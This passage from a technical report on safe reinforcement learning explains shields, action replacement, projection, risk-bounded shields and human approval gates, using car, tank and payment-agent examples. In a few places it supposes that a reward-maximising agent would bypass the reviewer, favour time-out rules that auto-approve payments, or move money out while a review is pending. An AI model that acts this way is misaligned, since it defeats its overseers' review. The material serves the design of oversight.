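The designer also supplies an abstraction, a simplified model that must allow everything the real environment can do. It may allow more, and it can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, so it can be finite even if the MDP has infinitely many states. The tank's abstraction covers the water level but not the energy use, which the agent learns from experience.

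The algorithm then combines the automaton and the abstraction into a two-player game. At each step, the environment player picks an observation that the abstraction allows, and the system player responds with an action. The system player wins if the game never enters the error state. The game treats random events as the environment player's choices, so an unlikely event counts as much as a likely one.

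The winning region $W$ is the set of game states from which the system player can avoid the error state forever. To find it, the algorithm starts with the set $W_0$ of all safe states and repeatedly computes

$$W_{i+1} = \{\, g \in W_i : \text{for every observation } l \text{ there is an action } a \text{ with } \delta(g, l, a) \in W_i \,\},$$

where $\delta$ gives the next game state. Each round removes the states from which the environment player can force an exit from the current set. When a round removes nothing, the remaining set is $W$. The shield permits the actions that keep the game inside it:

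$$\mathcal{A}(g, l) = \{\, a : \delta(g, l, a) \in W \,\}.$$

If the game starts in $W$, this set is never empty.

The tank's game has 602 states. The resulting shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres while nothing flowed out.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield blocks as little as its abstraction allows. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, nothing the agent did afterwards could rule out a later violation. With a crude abstraction, the shield can still block many actions that are safe in the real environment.

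### A car approaching a cliff

A car is at distance $x$ from a cliff and moving toward it at speed $v$. At each step, the agent changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, and the car then moves forward by its new speed. The car cannot reverse, and it crashes if its distance falls to 0 or below. At distance 5 and speed 2, the agent can choose a new speed of 1, 2 or 3.

| Action | New speed | New distance | Distance needed to stop | One-step check | Shield |
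|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1 | 4 | 0 | Allows | Allows |
| Keep speed | 2 | 3 | 1 | Allows | Allows |
| Accelerate | 3 | 2 | 3 | Allows | Blocks |

A one-step check allows all three because none causes an immediate crash. But after accelerating, the car is at distance 2 with speed 3. Even full braking only reduces the speed to 2, which takes the car over the edge.

The game has a simple solution here. Under full braking, a car at speed $v$ travels

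$$(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1 = \frac{v(v-1)}{2}$$

before it stops, so the winning region contains every state with $x > 0$ and $x > v(v-1)/2$. In effect, the shield sets a speed limit that falls as the cliff gets closer. The car's new speed can be at most 3 at distances of 7 to 10, 2 at distances of 4 to 6, and 1 at distances of 2 or 3. At distance 1, the car must stop.

The algorithm finds the same region by working backwards. The first round removes the state with distance 2 and speed 3, where every action causes a crash. The second removes distance 5 and speed 4, because braking there leads to the state just removed. The third removes distance 9 and speed 5 for the same reason. If the car's top speed is 5, the region is complete after four rounds.

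Looking ahead matters only when actions have later consequences, so in the payment example a shield against unreviewed payments would be identical to a mask.

### Checking before or after the agent chooses

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. It works like an action mask that also excludes actions that would lead to a violation later. A post-posed shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if necessary. It can protect an agent that has already been trained, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

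An agent can also give a post-posed shield a ranking of actions instead of a single action. The shield then runs the highest-ranked safe action, and selects another action only if every ranked action is unsafe.

After a correction, the learning algorithm can credit the reward to the action that ran. It must also give the blocked proposal either a penalty or the same reward as its replacement. A penalty teaches the agent to avoid the proposal but does not guarantee that it will, while an equal reward gives the agent no reason to avoid it. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training under either option.

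Alshiekh and colleagues show that the shield and the environment together form an ordinary MDP. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs therefore also converges with a shield, provided that the agent can observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. For example, at the same water level, the shield lets the agent close a valve that has been open for three seconds but not one that has been open for one second, so the agent must also observe how long the valve has been open. In the car example, the agent needs no extra information because the car's distance and speed determine which actions the shield permits.

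With a post-posed shield, the rule for choosing replacements must also stay the same throughout training, because otherwise the same proposal could have different effects early and late. The replacement can be random, with probabilities that depend on the state and the agent's ranking but not on time. This argument applies to algorithms with convergence proofs, such as Q-learning with a table of values, but few such proofs cover deep neural networks.

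In the experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster. One task was to drive around a block without hitting the walls. The shielded agent never crashed, but the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield enforced rules about when to surface, and the score did not change. In a grid world with a moving opponent, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for blocked ones found the best route.

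Each shield for the grid worlds, the driving task and the tank took at most two seconds to compute, but these problems are small. Krasowski and colleagues warn that constructing the automaton takes time exponential in the number of discrete states, so the method suits only small state spaces.

### Replacing an unsafe action

Action replacement runs a substitute whenever the proposed action is unsafe. The substitute can be a random safe action or the output of a failsafe controller, a simple program that always has a safe response. A failsafe controller needs only one safe action, so it can work when finding every safe action would take too long. A person could also supply the substitute.

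Replacement changes the MDP that the agent experiences. If $\pi_r(b \mid s)$ is the probability of choosing $b$ as the substitute, the new transition probabilities are

$$P_\varphi(s' \mid s, a) =
\begin{cases}
P(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } a \text{ is safe in } s, \\
\sum_b \pi_r(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, b) & \text{otherwise},
\end{cases}$$

and the reward changes in the same way. The second line does not contain $a$, so every unsafe proposal in a given state has the same effect. If the failsafe controller always brakes, for example, the agent at distance 5 and speed 2 gets the same result by proposing to accelerate as by proposing to brake.

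### Projecting onto the permitted actions

Projection runs the permitted action closest to the one the agent proposed, so it needs a way to measure the distance between actions. It suits continuous actions such as steering angles and motor forces.

The simplest case is a single linear constraint $g \cdot a \le C$. The vector $g$ describes how much each component of the action adds to some dangerous quantity, such as temperature, and $C$ is how much that quantity may still rise. The projected action $a^*$ solves

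$$\min_{a^*} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert a^* - a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g \cdot a^* \le C.$$

With a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, the KKT conditions are

$$a^* - a + \lambda g = 0, \qquad g \cdot a^* \le C, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda\,(g \cdot a^* - C) = 0.$$

The first condition gives $a^* = a - \lambda g$, so any correction moves the action straight back along $g$. If the proposal already satisfies the constraint, $\lambda = 0$ and the action does not change. Otherwise $\lambda$ must be positive, so the last condition requires $g \cdot a^* = C$. Substituting for $a^*$ gives $g \cdot a - \lambda\,(g \cdot g) = C$, and both cases together give

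$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{g \cdot a - C}{g \cdot g}\right), \qquad a^* = a - \lambda g.$$

For $a = (3, 1)$, $g = (1, 2)$ and $C = 3$, the proposal scores $3 + 2 = 5$, which exceeds the limit by 2. Since $g \cdot g = 5$, the multiplier is 0.4 and the corrected action is $(2.6, 0.2)$. This scores $2.6 + 0.4 = 3$, exactly the limit. The system recalculates this multiplier for each action, whereas a Lagrange multiplier in training builds up over many episodes.

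*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), by Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, uses this formula. Krasowski and colleagues class the method among those with probabilistic models, which can occasionally miss an unsafe action. The projection is only as accurate as $g$. If the true value of $g$ in the example is $(1, 2.5)$, the corrected action scores 3.1 and breaks the limit. Lowering $C$ to 2.9 would change the corrected action to $(2.58, 0.16)$, whose true score of 2.98 is within the original limit.

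With several constraints, applying the formula to each in turn can fail. Suppose the second component of the action must also be at least 0.5. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 gives $(2.6, 0.5)$, which scores 3.6 and breaks the first constraint again. The nearest action that satisfies both constraints is $(2, 0.5)$. A quadratic programme solver can find such points.

A linear constraint on the action can also protect a system over time. A control barrier function $h(s)$ is positive inside a safe region and zero on its boundary. If the state changes at the rate $m(s) + b(s)\,a$, the constraint is

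$$\nabla h(s) \cdot \big(m(s) + b(s)\,a\big) \ge -\alpha(h(s)),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. This limits how fast the system may approach the boundary, and the limit tightens as it gets closer. For a robot that directly controls its speed towards a wall, $h$ can be its distance from the wall. With $\alpha(h) = h/2$, the robot may approach at a speed of up to 2 from a distance of 4, but only 0.5 from a distance of 1.

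Finding a suitable $h$ is often difficult, especially when obstacles move. Another method, model predictive control, searches for a whole sequence of actions. The first action must be as close as possible to the proposal, and the sequence must end in a region where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If the search fails at some step, the system continues with the last successful plan.

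Projection tends to leave the system close to danger. In the cliff example, the agent proposes to accelerate when the car is at distance 5 and speed 2. Projection picks the nearest permitted action, which is to keep the same speed. This leaves the car at distance 3, where braking is the only permitted action. A failsafe controller would brake immediately, leaving the car at distance 4 and speed 1, where all three actions are permitted. Krasowski and colleagues saw this effect in their experiments, where a few unsafe proposals in a row left very few safe actions.

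Projection also makes the agent explore unevenly. If the agent proposes values uniformly between −1 and 1 but only those up to 0.5 are safe, it executes exactly 0.5 a quarter of the time. Random replacement would spread those actions across the safe range.

### The pendulum and quadrotor benchmark

In an early study, Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on two simulated tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They tested five algorithms with ten random seeds each: soft actor-critic, the related method TD3, deep Q-learning, and versions of PPO with discrete and continuous actions. Training lasted 60,000 steps for the pendulum and 200,000 for the quadrotor.

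Replacement and projection, like masking, never violated a safety limit, whereas the unprotected algorithms did so during training. The theory predicts this result because the experiments satisfied its assumptions. The comparison is more useful for showing how much each method reduces reward.

The table shows PPO's results on the quadrotor after training. The intervention rate is the share of steps on which the system changed the agent's action. "With penalty" means the agent lost a fixed amount of reward after each intervention during training.

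| Method | Reward, continuous actions | Interventions | Reward, discrete actions | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | −0.86 | – | −0.11 | – |
| Random safe replacement | −0.39 | 23% | −0.13 | 2% |
| Random safe replacement, with penalty | −0.28 | 10% | −0.11 | 0% |
| Failsafe replacement | −0.27 | 27% | −0.34 | 41% |
| Failsafe replacement, with penalty | −0.31 | 8% | −0.19 | 1% |
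| Projection | −0.31 | 47% | −0.34 | 46% |
| Projection, with penalty | −0.33 | 44% | −0.24 | 2% |
| Masking | −0.43 | – | −0.25 | – |

With continuous actions, unprotected PPO failed at the task and had a violation rate of 94%. With discrete actions, it did as well as the best protected agent and had no violations after training. Many of the differences between protected agents are small compared with the standard deviations, which are mostly around 0.1.

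Averaged over all five algorithms, replacement earned more reward than projection or masking. Penalizing interventions improved both replacement and projection, probably because it gave the agent a reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. The penalty also lowered intervention rates, so the agent depended less on the safety system.

Training PPO on the executed action instead of the proposed one worked badly. With random replacement and continuous actions, the reward fell to −0.43 and the system intervened on 86% of steps. PPO assumes that its training data come from its current policy, but substituted actions do not. TD3 can learn from other policies' actions, and with projection it did slightly better when trained on the executed action, at −0.21 compared with −0.25.

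The pendulum task was easier, and most methods earned similar rewards on it. One exception was discrete PPO with projection when it was trained on the executed action. It scored −0.52, compared with −0.15 when trained on the proposed action.

Krasowski and colleagues recommend against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller. Projection was harder to implement, and small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation problem without a solution. However, the quadrotor has only six state variables, and their way of checking actions takes too much computation for much larger systems. The ranking might therefore differ in more complex tasks.

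### Shields that accept some risk

A shield that treats random outcomes as an opponent's moves can be too strict to be useful. Suppose the car's brakes fail on 10% of attempts, leaving its speed unchanged. The environment player can make the brakes fail every time, so a moving car is never guaranteed to stop, and the shield would never let a stationary car move.

A probabilistic shield instead limits the probability of a violation. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of a violation if the agent takes it and then behaves as safely as possible. For a limit of $h$ steps,

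$$\text{risk}(s, a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, \min_\pi \mathbb{P}_\pi[\text{violation within } h - 1 \text{ steps from } s'].$$

The shield permits every action whose risk is at most a chosen threshold. With unreliable brakes and no limit on the number of steps, the risks at distance 5 and speed 2 are 1.1% for braking, 10.9% for keeping the same speed and 100% for accelerating. A threshold of 5% therefore permits only braking.

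With a threshold of 1%, no action would qualify, so the shield would permit the least risky one, which is still braking. The risk can therefore exceed the threshold, and the car has to start from a safe enough position for the threshold to hold. The shield also has to look far enough ahead, which means at least five steps for a perfectly reliable car with a top speed of 5, because a crash can become unavoidable that far in advance.

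A threshold for each action does not limit the total risk over an episode. In the payment example, suppose that any wrongful payment in a batch of 100 claims counts as a violation. Each proposal has a risk of only 2%, because the agent could refuse every later claim. A 5% threshold therefore permits them all, but if the agent proposes paying all 100 claims, the probability of a violation is about 87%.

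Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by tracking how much risk remains. Their shield starts with an allowance $y$ equal to the permitted probability of violation. At each step, the agent chooses an action and assigns an allowance $v(s')$ to each possible next state. A state where the violation has already happened has an allowance of 1. If the transition probabilities are known, the expected allowance after the step cannot exceed the current one:

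$$\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\big] \le y.$$

The agent cannot assign a state a risk allowance below the shield's upper bound on the lowest risk achievable from that state. This prevents the agent from using up allowance that it will need later.

The batch has an allowance of 0.05, and the first proposal uses 0.02. If nothing goes wrong, the remaining allowance is $(0.05 - 0.02)/0.98$, or about 0.031. A second proposal reduces it to about 0.011, which is too little to make a third with certainty. The agent can make a third with probability 54%, after which it must refuse every remaining claim.

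### Unknown transition probabilities

A probabilistic shield is computed from the probability of each outcome, but designers usually have to estimate these probabilities from data. If the brakes worked in all of the first 100 tests, the simplest estimate of their failure rate is zero. A shield based on this estimate would assign no risk to keeping the same speed at distance 5 and speed 2.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead give each transition probability a confidence interval. For 100 tests without a failure, the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 3.6%. The shield then assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals, which here gives a 3.7% risk for keeping the same speed. Formally, the model is a robust MDP, with a set $\mathcal{P}(s, a)$ of possible distributions $\mu$ for each state and action. If $\rho$ is the agent's joint distribution over actions and allowances, the condition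 becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(a, v) \sim \rho}\Big[\sup_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, v(s')\Big] \le y.$$

All the intervals must hold at once, so each needs a higher confidence level than the model as a whole. In a model with 1,000 transitions, an overall confidence of 95% requires an error rate of 0.00005 per interval. The upper limit for the brakes with no observed failures then rises from 3.6% to about 10%.

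No amount of testing can prove that an event is impossible, so the designer must know which transitions can occur or assume a minimum probability for any that do. Given that assumption, every policy the shield permits provably satisfies the safety limit on the real MDP if the true probabilities lie within the robust MDP's uncertainty sets. Under further conditions on the abstraction, for any safe policy of the robust MDP, the shield permits a policy with nearly the same return.

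The gap between the return and the best possible return on the real MDP is harder to bound. One of their results for undiscounted returns contains a constant that grows exponentially with the number of states, though the safety guarantee doesn't depend on this constant. With ten states and a parameter of 0.1 for the smallest probabilities, their conservative estimate of the constant is $10^{11}$.

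They tested the method on media streaming, a grid world with coloured bombs and a version of Pacman, with two variants of each. They collected between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state and action from a simulator. The robust shields met the required safety level in every case where they could construct one. Shields based on simple estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety level when the samples were small or moderate in number.

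In the slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could guarantee the required safety. With more data, the rewards approached those obtained with a shield built from the true probabilities. The proof is stronger evidence of safety than the measurements, because each measurement used only 15 episodes, and a policy that violates the constraint in 5% of episodes would get through 15 without a violation about 46% of the time.

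The method also needs samples of dangerous actions. A simulator can supply these without harm, but the guarantee then applies to the real system only if the simulator's probabilities match the real ones.

### When the model's assumptions fail

A shield can stop working if the environment does something that its abstraction excludes. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction, so the system player then wins automatically and the game moves to a "paradise state", where every action is permitted. If a car's model assumes that the brakes never fail, a single failure switches off the shield just when the car needs it. A designer should treat this state as an alarm and hand control to a failsafe program.

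The designer can then replace the failed assumption in the specification with a weaker one and compute a new shield. The table shows how this changes the options at distance 5 and speed 2.

| Assumption about the brakes | Longest stopping distance from speed $v$ | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| They never fail | $v(v-1)/2$ | Brake or keep speed |
| They never fail twice in a row | $v^2$ | Brake |
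| They can fail any number of times | No limit | None |

With the second assumption, the car may travel 2, 1 and 1 before it stops, which leaves it at distance 1. The repaired shield must also record whether the last braking attempt failed. At distance 3 and speed 2, the car is safe immediately after a failure, because the next attempt is guaranteed to work. Otherwise, it may be unable to stop in time. The agent must also observe whether the last attempt failed, or the convergence argument no longer applies.

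The weakest assumption makes the rule impossible to guarantee once the car is moving. The designer must then relax the rule itself, for example by accepting a small probability of a crash.

A system can also prepare for its assumptions to fail. Krasowski and colleagues describe work by Fulton and Platzer in which a monitor compares each observed transition with the model. If the designer supplies several candidate models, the safety guarantee holds as long as one of them is correct throughout.

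### Tools for building shields

Shielding is little used in practical reinforcement learning. Pranger and Könighofer attribute this partly to a lack of software, since most researchers train agents in Python, while Tempest, the existing tool for probabilistic shields, ran from the command line. They have released TempestPy, a Python library that connects Tempest to Gymnasium, a standard interface for training environments.

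To use TempestPy, the user writes a model of the environment in PRISM, a language for probabilistic systems, and specifies a safety property and a risk threshold. In the sample code, the property is that the agent does not reach an unsafe state within 15 steps, and the threshold is 5%. TempestPy calculates the risk of every action once, before training, and stores the results, so the user can change the threshold without repeating the calculation.

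During training, a wrapper around the environment either supplies a mask or corrects the chosen action. The user decides how to correct it, for example by braking, choosing the least risky action or taking the safe action with the highest Q-value. Because Q-values change during training, the last option meets the condition for convergence only if the designer treats them as the agent's own ranking of actions.

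The library also handles games in which other agents act as opponents, and it uses sound algorithms by default. Approximate methods can stop too early and underestimate a risk, so a shield based on them might permit an action whose risk is above the threshold.

Writing the model remains the main difficulty. For a collection of small grid worlds called MiniGridSafe, the software generates the model automatically. In other environments, the user has to write both the model and a function that converts each observation into a state of the model. If this function places the car at distance 7 when it is at distance 5, the shield will let the car accelerate towards the cliff.

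## Human approval as part of the transition dynamics

A shield applies a fixed rule to each proposed action, whereas at an approval gate a person decides, so the same proposal may be approved on one occasion and refused on another. To the agent, a reviewer who refuses some proposals is like brakes that sometimes fail, because in both cases the agent chooses an action and something outside it determines, with certain probabilities, what happens next. A designer can therefore include the reviewer's behaviour in the transition probabilities, which gives an ordinary MDP in which the agent's actions are proposals.

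### Gated dynamics and reward

Let $g(s,a)$ be the probability that the reviewer approves proposal $a$ in state $s$, and let $b(s)$ be the fallback action. If the reviewer approves, the environment responds to $a$. Otherwise it responds to $b(s)$. Averaging over the verdict gives the gated dynamics

$$P_g(s' \mid s,a) = g(s,a)\,P(s' \mid s,a) + \big(1-g(s,a)\big)\,P(s' \mid s,b(s)).$$

The reward and cost average in the same way, and the reward also loses a review fee $f(s,a)$:

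$$\begin{aligned}
r_g(s,a) &= g(s,a)\,r(s,a) + \big(1-g(s,a)\big)\,r(s,b(s)) - f(s,a), \\
c_g(s,a) &= g(s,a)\,c(s,a) + \big(1-g(s,a)\big)\,c(s,b(s)).
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the delivery robot must ask a guard before it crosses the closed corridor. The guard agrees 60% of the time, and otherwise the robot takes the long way round. If crossing saves three minutes, worth a reward of 3, and each request carries a penalty of 0.5, then asking gains $0.6 \times 3 - 0.5 = 1.3$ on average. Actions that need no review fit the same formulas with $g = 1$ and $f = 0$.

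For each state and proposal, $P_g$ is a weighted average of two probability distributions, so its entries are non-negative and sum to one. It depends only on the current state and the proposal, so the gated process is an MDP. If the reviewer always approves safe actions and always refuses unsafe ones, $g$ is either 1 or 0, and the gate behaves exactly like a failsafe controller that replaces unsafe actions.

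### The Bellman equation with a gate

The best value the agent can achieve behind the gate satisfies

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r_g(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_g(s' \mid s,a)\,V^*(s') \Big\}.$$

Let $Q(s,x) = r(s,x) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,x)\,V^*(s')$ be the value of actually running action $x$ now and continuing behind the gate afterwards. The equation then becomes

$$V^*(s) = Q(s,b(s)) + \max_a \Big\{ g(s,a)\,\big[Q(s,a) - Q(s,b(s))\big] - f(s,a) \Big\}.$$

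The agent scores a proposal by multiplying its gain over the fallback by its chance of approval, then subtracting the fee. Before the fee, a proposal worth 10 more than the fallback with a 30% chance of approval scores 3, while one worth 5 more with a 90% chance scores 4.5. The agent should make the second proposal, even though the first would be better if approved. This preference for proposals the reviewer is likely to accept also causes the gate's side effects on learning.

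Standard algorithms apply without change. Value iteration repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 rounds reduce the error to below 1% of its starting size. Tabular Q-learning also converges under its usual conditions if it updates the value of the proposal. One condition is that the agent keeps trying every proposal in every state. Refusals don't help meet it because they only run the fallback.

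The gated problem is a constrained MDP with $P_g$ and $c_g$ in place of $P$ and $c$, so the earlier results on budgets also apply to it. The linear programme over occupancy measures solves it when there are finitely many states and proposals, and the duality gap is zero under the same conditions as before.

### A reviewer who sees more than the agent

The formula for $P_g$ assumes that, for a given state and proposal, the verdict is independent of what the action would lead to. The payment reviewer violates this assumption by approving 90% of rightful claims but only 10% of wrongful ones. The overall approval rate is 74%. Using that average in the formula for $c_g$ gives a cost of $0.74 \times 0.2 = 0.148$ per proposal, which would be correct for a reviewer who approved 74% of claims at random.

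To repair the model, let $z$ be the information that only the reviewer has, and let $h(z \mid s)$ be its probability. Then

$$P_g(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_z h(z \mid s)\Big[g(s,z,a)\,P(s' \mid s,z,a) + \big(1-g(s,z,a)\big)\,P(s' \mid s,z,b(s))\Big],$$

and the reward and cost change in the same way. For the payment agent, $z$ is whether the claim is rightful, and the cost of a proposal is $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$. The agent never needs to observe $z$. Its problem remains an MDP over proposals as long as $z$ takes a fresh value at each step.

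Resubmission breaks that condition. Out of 100 proposed claims, the reviewer refuses 26, and 18 of those claims are wrongful. Suppose the agent resubmits all 26 and the reviewer judges each one afresh with the same error rates. The reviewer then approves only about 35% of them, so a single approval rate of 74% no longer describes the gate. After a third round of review, the agent has made 5.42 wrongful payments per 100 claims, more than its budget of five. A designer who allows resubmission must record in the state how many times the reviewer has already refused the claim.

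### The payment example solved

Suppose the company masks "pay at once", so the agent can only refuse a claim or propose payment. If it proposes payment for every claim, the expected outcome for 100 claims is as follows.

| Claims | Paid | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Rightful (80) | 72 | 8 |
| Wrongful (20) | 2 | 18 |

The 74 payments earn 740 and the reviews cost 50, leaving a return of 690, or 6.9 per claim. The constraint cost is 0.02 per claim, well within the budget of 0.05. Refusing a claim earns nothing, so always proposing is the best policy, and the multiplier is zero.

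Without a reviewer, the best policy within the budget earned 2.5 per claim and made five wrongful payments per hundred. The gate improves both figures because the reviewer can tell valid claims from invalid ones, which the agent could not do however its penalty or probabilities were adjusted. The mask is still necessary because an agent that maximised reward alone would bypass the reviewer to earn 10 by paying at once.

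If the company sets a tighter budget, say 0.01, the agent must leave half the claims alone, and the multiplier becomes $6.9 / 0.02 = 345$. The multiplier is this large because the agent makes 50 proposals for each wrongful payment, and those proposals earn 345 in total.

### Published models with the same structure

Most of the theory comes from work on algorithms that advise people. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model a person who follows a recommendation with probability $\theta$ and otherwise follows their usual policy, called the baseline. They prove that finding the best recommendations is equivalent to solving an ordinary MDP with averaged transitions and rewards, and that some optimal recommendation policy is deterministic. An approval gate fits this model if the baseline policy always runs the fallback and every proposal has the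 same probability of approval.

*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) offers a closer model, in which the probability that the person accepts advice can depend on both the state and the advice. The machine can also give no advice, and each piece of advice may carry a fixed penalty. If the person's own policy is always to run the fallback, this model gives the gated dynamics for any other proposal. Both the formula with the reviewer's private information $z$ and the payment figures were constructed for this report from the definitions.

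An algorithm that ignores the possibility of refusal can do worse than no algorithm at all. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give an example with two routes to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The recommended route passes through a state with a bonus of 0.1, but a person who reverts to habit there enters a state that gives a reward of −1 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the person's usual route is worth 8.1, and the recommended one is worth 8.19 if the person follows every recommendation. If the person follows each one with 90% probability, the value drops to 6.72. The loss can be arbitrarily large if the discount factor is close enough to 1.

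Solving the averaged MDP avoids this loss. In the example, the resulting policy recommends the risky route only if the person follows more than about 98.9% of recommendations. With an approval gate, the fallback of doing nothing may be harmless before a transfer begins but not when the transfer is half finished. An agent that plans with the gated equation accounts for this before it makes its first proposal.

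The loss is smaller in less extreme problems. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's simulation of machine maintenance, recommendations that ignored overrides lost up to 13% of the achievable return when the person's habit was never to repair the machine. There was no loss if the person followed at least 88% of recommendations.

Both papers prove that the best achievable return never falls as people follow more of the advice. This result doesn't extend to harm. If the payment reviewer approved everything, the agent's return would rise from 6.9 to 9.5, but wrongful payments would rise tenfold.

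If the approval probabilities are the only unknown, the agent can learn faster than a general algorithm. Chen and colleagues' method starts with every approval probability set to 1 and lowers the estimates as the person refuses proposals. For problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, they show that the policy is more than $\epsilon$ short of optimal in at most about $H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes. The bound for a general model-based method is $H$ times larger. An agent trained this way will make too many proposals early on, and a reviewer has to read them all.

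### Waiting for a verdict

These models assume that the person responds immediately. Real reviewers take time, during which the agent's proposed action has neither run nor failed. The designer can keep the problem an MDP by adding the pending proposal to the state, since a state by definition includes everything the next transition depends on.

Suppose a verdict arrives with probability $q$ at each step, starting with the step after the proposal. While proposal $a$ is pending, the agent chooses an interim action $i$ from those that the rules allow. The value of waiting in state $s$ is then

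$$W(s,a) = \max_i \Big\{ r(s,i) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,i)\,\big[q\,U(s',a) + (1-q)\,W(s',a)\big] \Big\},$$

where $U(s',a) = g(s',a)\,Q(s',a) + (1-g(s',a))\,Q(s',b(s'))$ is the value at the moment the verdict arrives.

If nothing else happens during the wait, the state stays the same and the interim reward is zero, so the equation reduces to $W = \gamma\,[qU + (1-q)W]$. Its solution is

$$W = \frac{\gamma q}{1-\gamma(1-q)}\,U.$$

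With $q = 0.25$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor is $0.225/0.325 \approx 0.692$, so an approved reward keeps about 69% of its value. If the payment agent pays the fee when it submits the claim, its return from a proposal falls from 6.9 to $0.692 \times 7.4 - 0.5 = 4.62$.

Discounting can also make a delayed gate look safer than it is. If the designer discounts costs as well as rewards, the expected cost of a proposal falls from 0.02 to about 0.014, even though the agent makes just as many wrongful payments. A budget on the number of wrongful payments should count them without a discount.

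What the agent does while it waits matters as much as the delay. An agent that waits idly can submit a claim only about once every four steps, the average time to a verdict. If it moves on to other claims, it can submit one at every step, and about four will be pending at any time. But the state must then list every pending claim. With ten kinds of claim and up to three pending at once, there are 1,331 possible lists, which multiplies the number of states in the original problem by 1,331. The rules must also stop the agent from submitting the same claim twice, or from getting the money out another way while it waits.

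The state may change while a proposal awaits review. If another department settles an invoice while the payment agent's proposal is pending, a late approval leads to a double payment. The equation for $W$ covers this case because the approved action runs in the new state $s'$. It also relies on the assumption that the reviewer judges the proposal in $s'$. A reviewer who works from the details submitted with the proposal is judging the old state, so the designer must keep a copy of the old state in the MDP's state. The system should repeat its mask or shield check just before an approved action runs.

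### Time-outs

If a time-out ends the wait after a fixed number of steps, the state must also record how long each proposal has waited. With an eight-step limit, the number of possible lists grows from 1,331 to 531,441.

What happens at the time-out strongly affects safety. The table shows the payment example with $q = 0.25$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, with discounting applied to the return but not to the wrongful payments.

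| Rule | Claims paid | Wrongful payments per claim | Return per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict arrives at once | 74% | 0.020 | 6.90 |
| Wait as long as necessary | 74% | 0.020 | 4.62 |
| Refuse after 8 steps | 67% | 0.018 | 4.40 |
| Pay after 8 steps | 77% | 0.038 | 4.83 |
| Pay after 3 steps | 85% | 0.096 | 6.12 |

Refusing after eight steps reduces the agent's return only slightly, because just 10% of verdicts take longer and discounting has already reduced their value. Paying after eight steps nearly doubles the number of wrongful payments, since one in five of the claims the reviewer never reached is wrongful. To stay within the budget under this rule, the company would have to wait at least seven steps. The agent's return is higher with the shorter wait, so an agent maximising reward alone would choose the more dangerous rule.

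*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for personal software agents in which a component called PermissionBridge requires explicit authorisation before high-risk operations, so silence cannot count as approval. The agent can also ask the user to clarify a request, which in the MDP is another action that leads to a pending state.

### Edited proposals

Reviewers often change a proposal instead of refusing it. Let $e(x \mid s,a)$ be the probability that action $x$ runs when the agent proposes $a$. The dynamics become

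$$P_e(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_x e(x \mid s,a)\,P(s' \mid s,x).$$

The simple gate is the case where $x$ is either $a$ or $b(s)$. In the model by Chen and colleagues, a person who rejects the advice picks another action in proportion to how often they would normally choose it, which gives a different $e$. Suppose the payment reviewer pays half of each of the eight rightful claims in every hundred that they would otherwise refuse. If half a payment earns a reward of 5, the return rises from 6.9 to 7.3.

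The reviewer may also be able to switch the agent off. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) includes this option by adding an "off" state that the system never leaves. In this model, a human who intervenes can substitute another action or shut the system down, and the transition probabilities include both outcomes.

### When the verdict depends on something else

The gated model is valid only if the verdict's probability depends only on the modelled state and the proposal. Reviewer fatigue often violates this condition. Suppose a reviewer approves 10% of wrongful claims among the first 50 claims of the day and 30% after that. At 100 claims a day, the average cost is 0.04 per claim, which is within the budget, but above 200 claims a day it exceeds 0.05. An approval rate measured on quiet days would therefore be too low for busy ones. Adding the number of reviews so far that day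 to the state makes the model valid again.

A reviewer's average approval rate is not enough to determine the agent's return if the reviewer's moods or habits last from one verdict to the next. Suppose a payment needs two approvals in a row on the same day, and the reviewer approves half of all requests. If the verdicts are independent, 25% of payments go through. But if the reviewer approves everything on some days and nothing on others, 50% go through. The designer would have to add the reviewer's mood to the state, or the agent's estimate of that mood if the agent cannot observe it.

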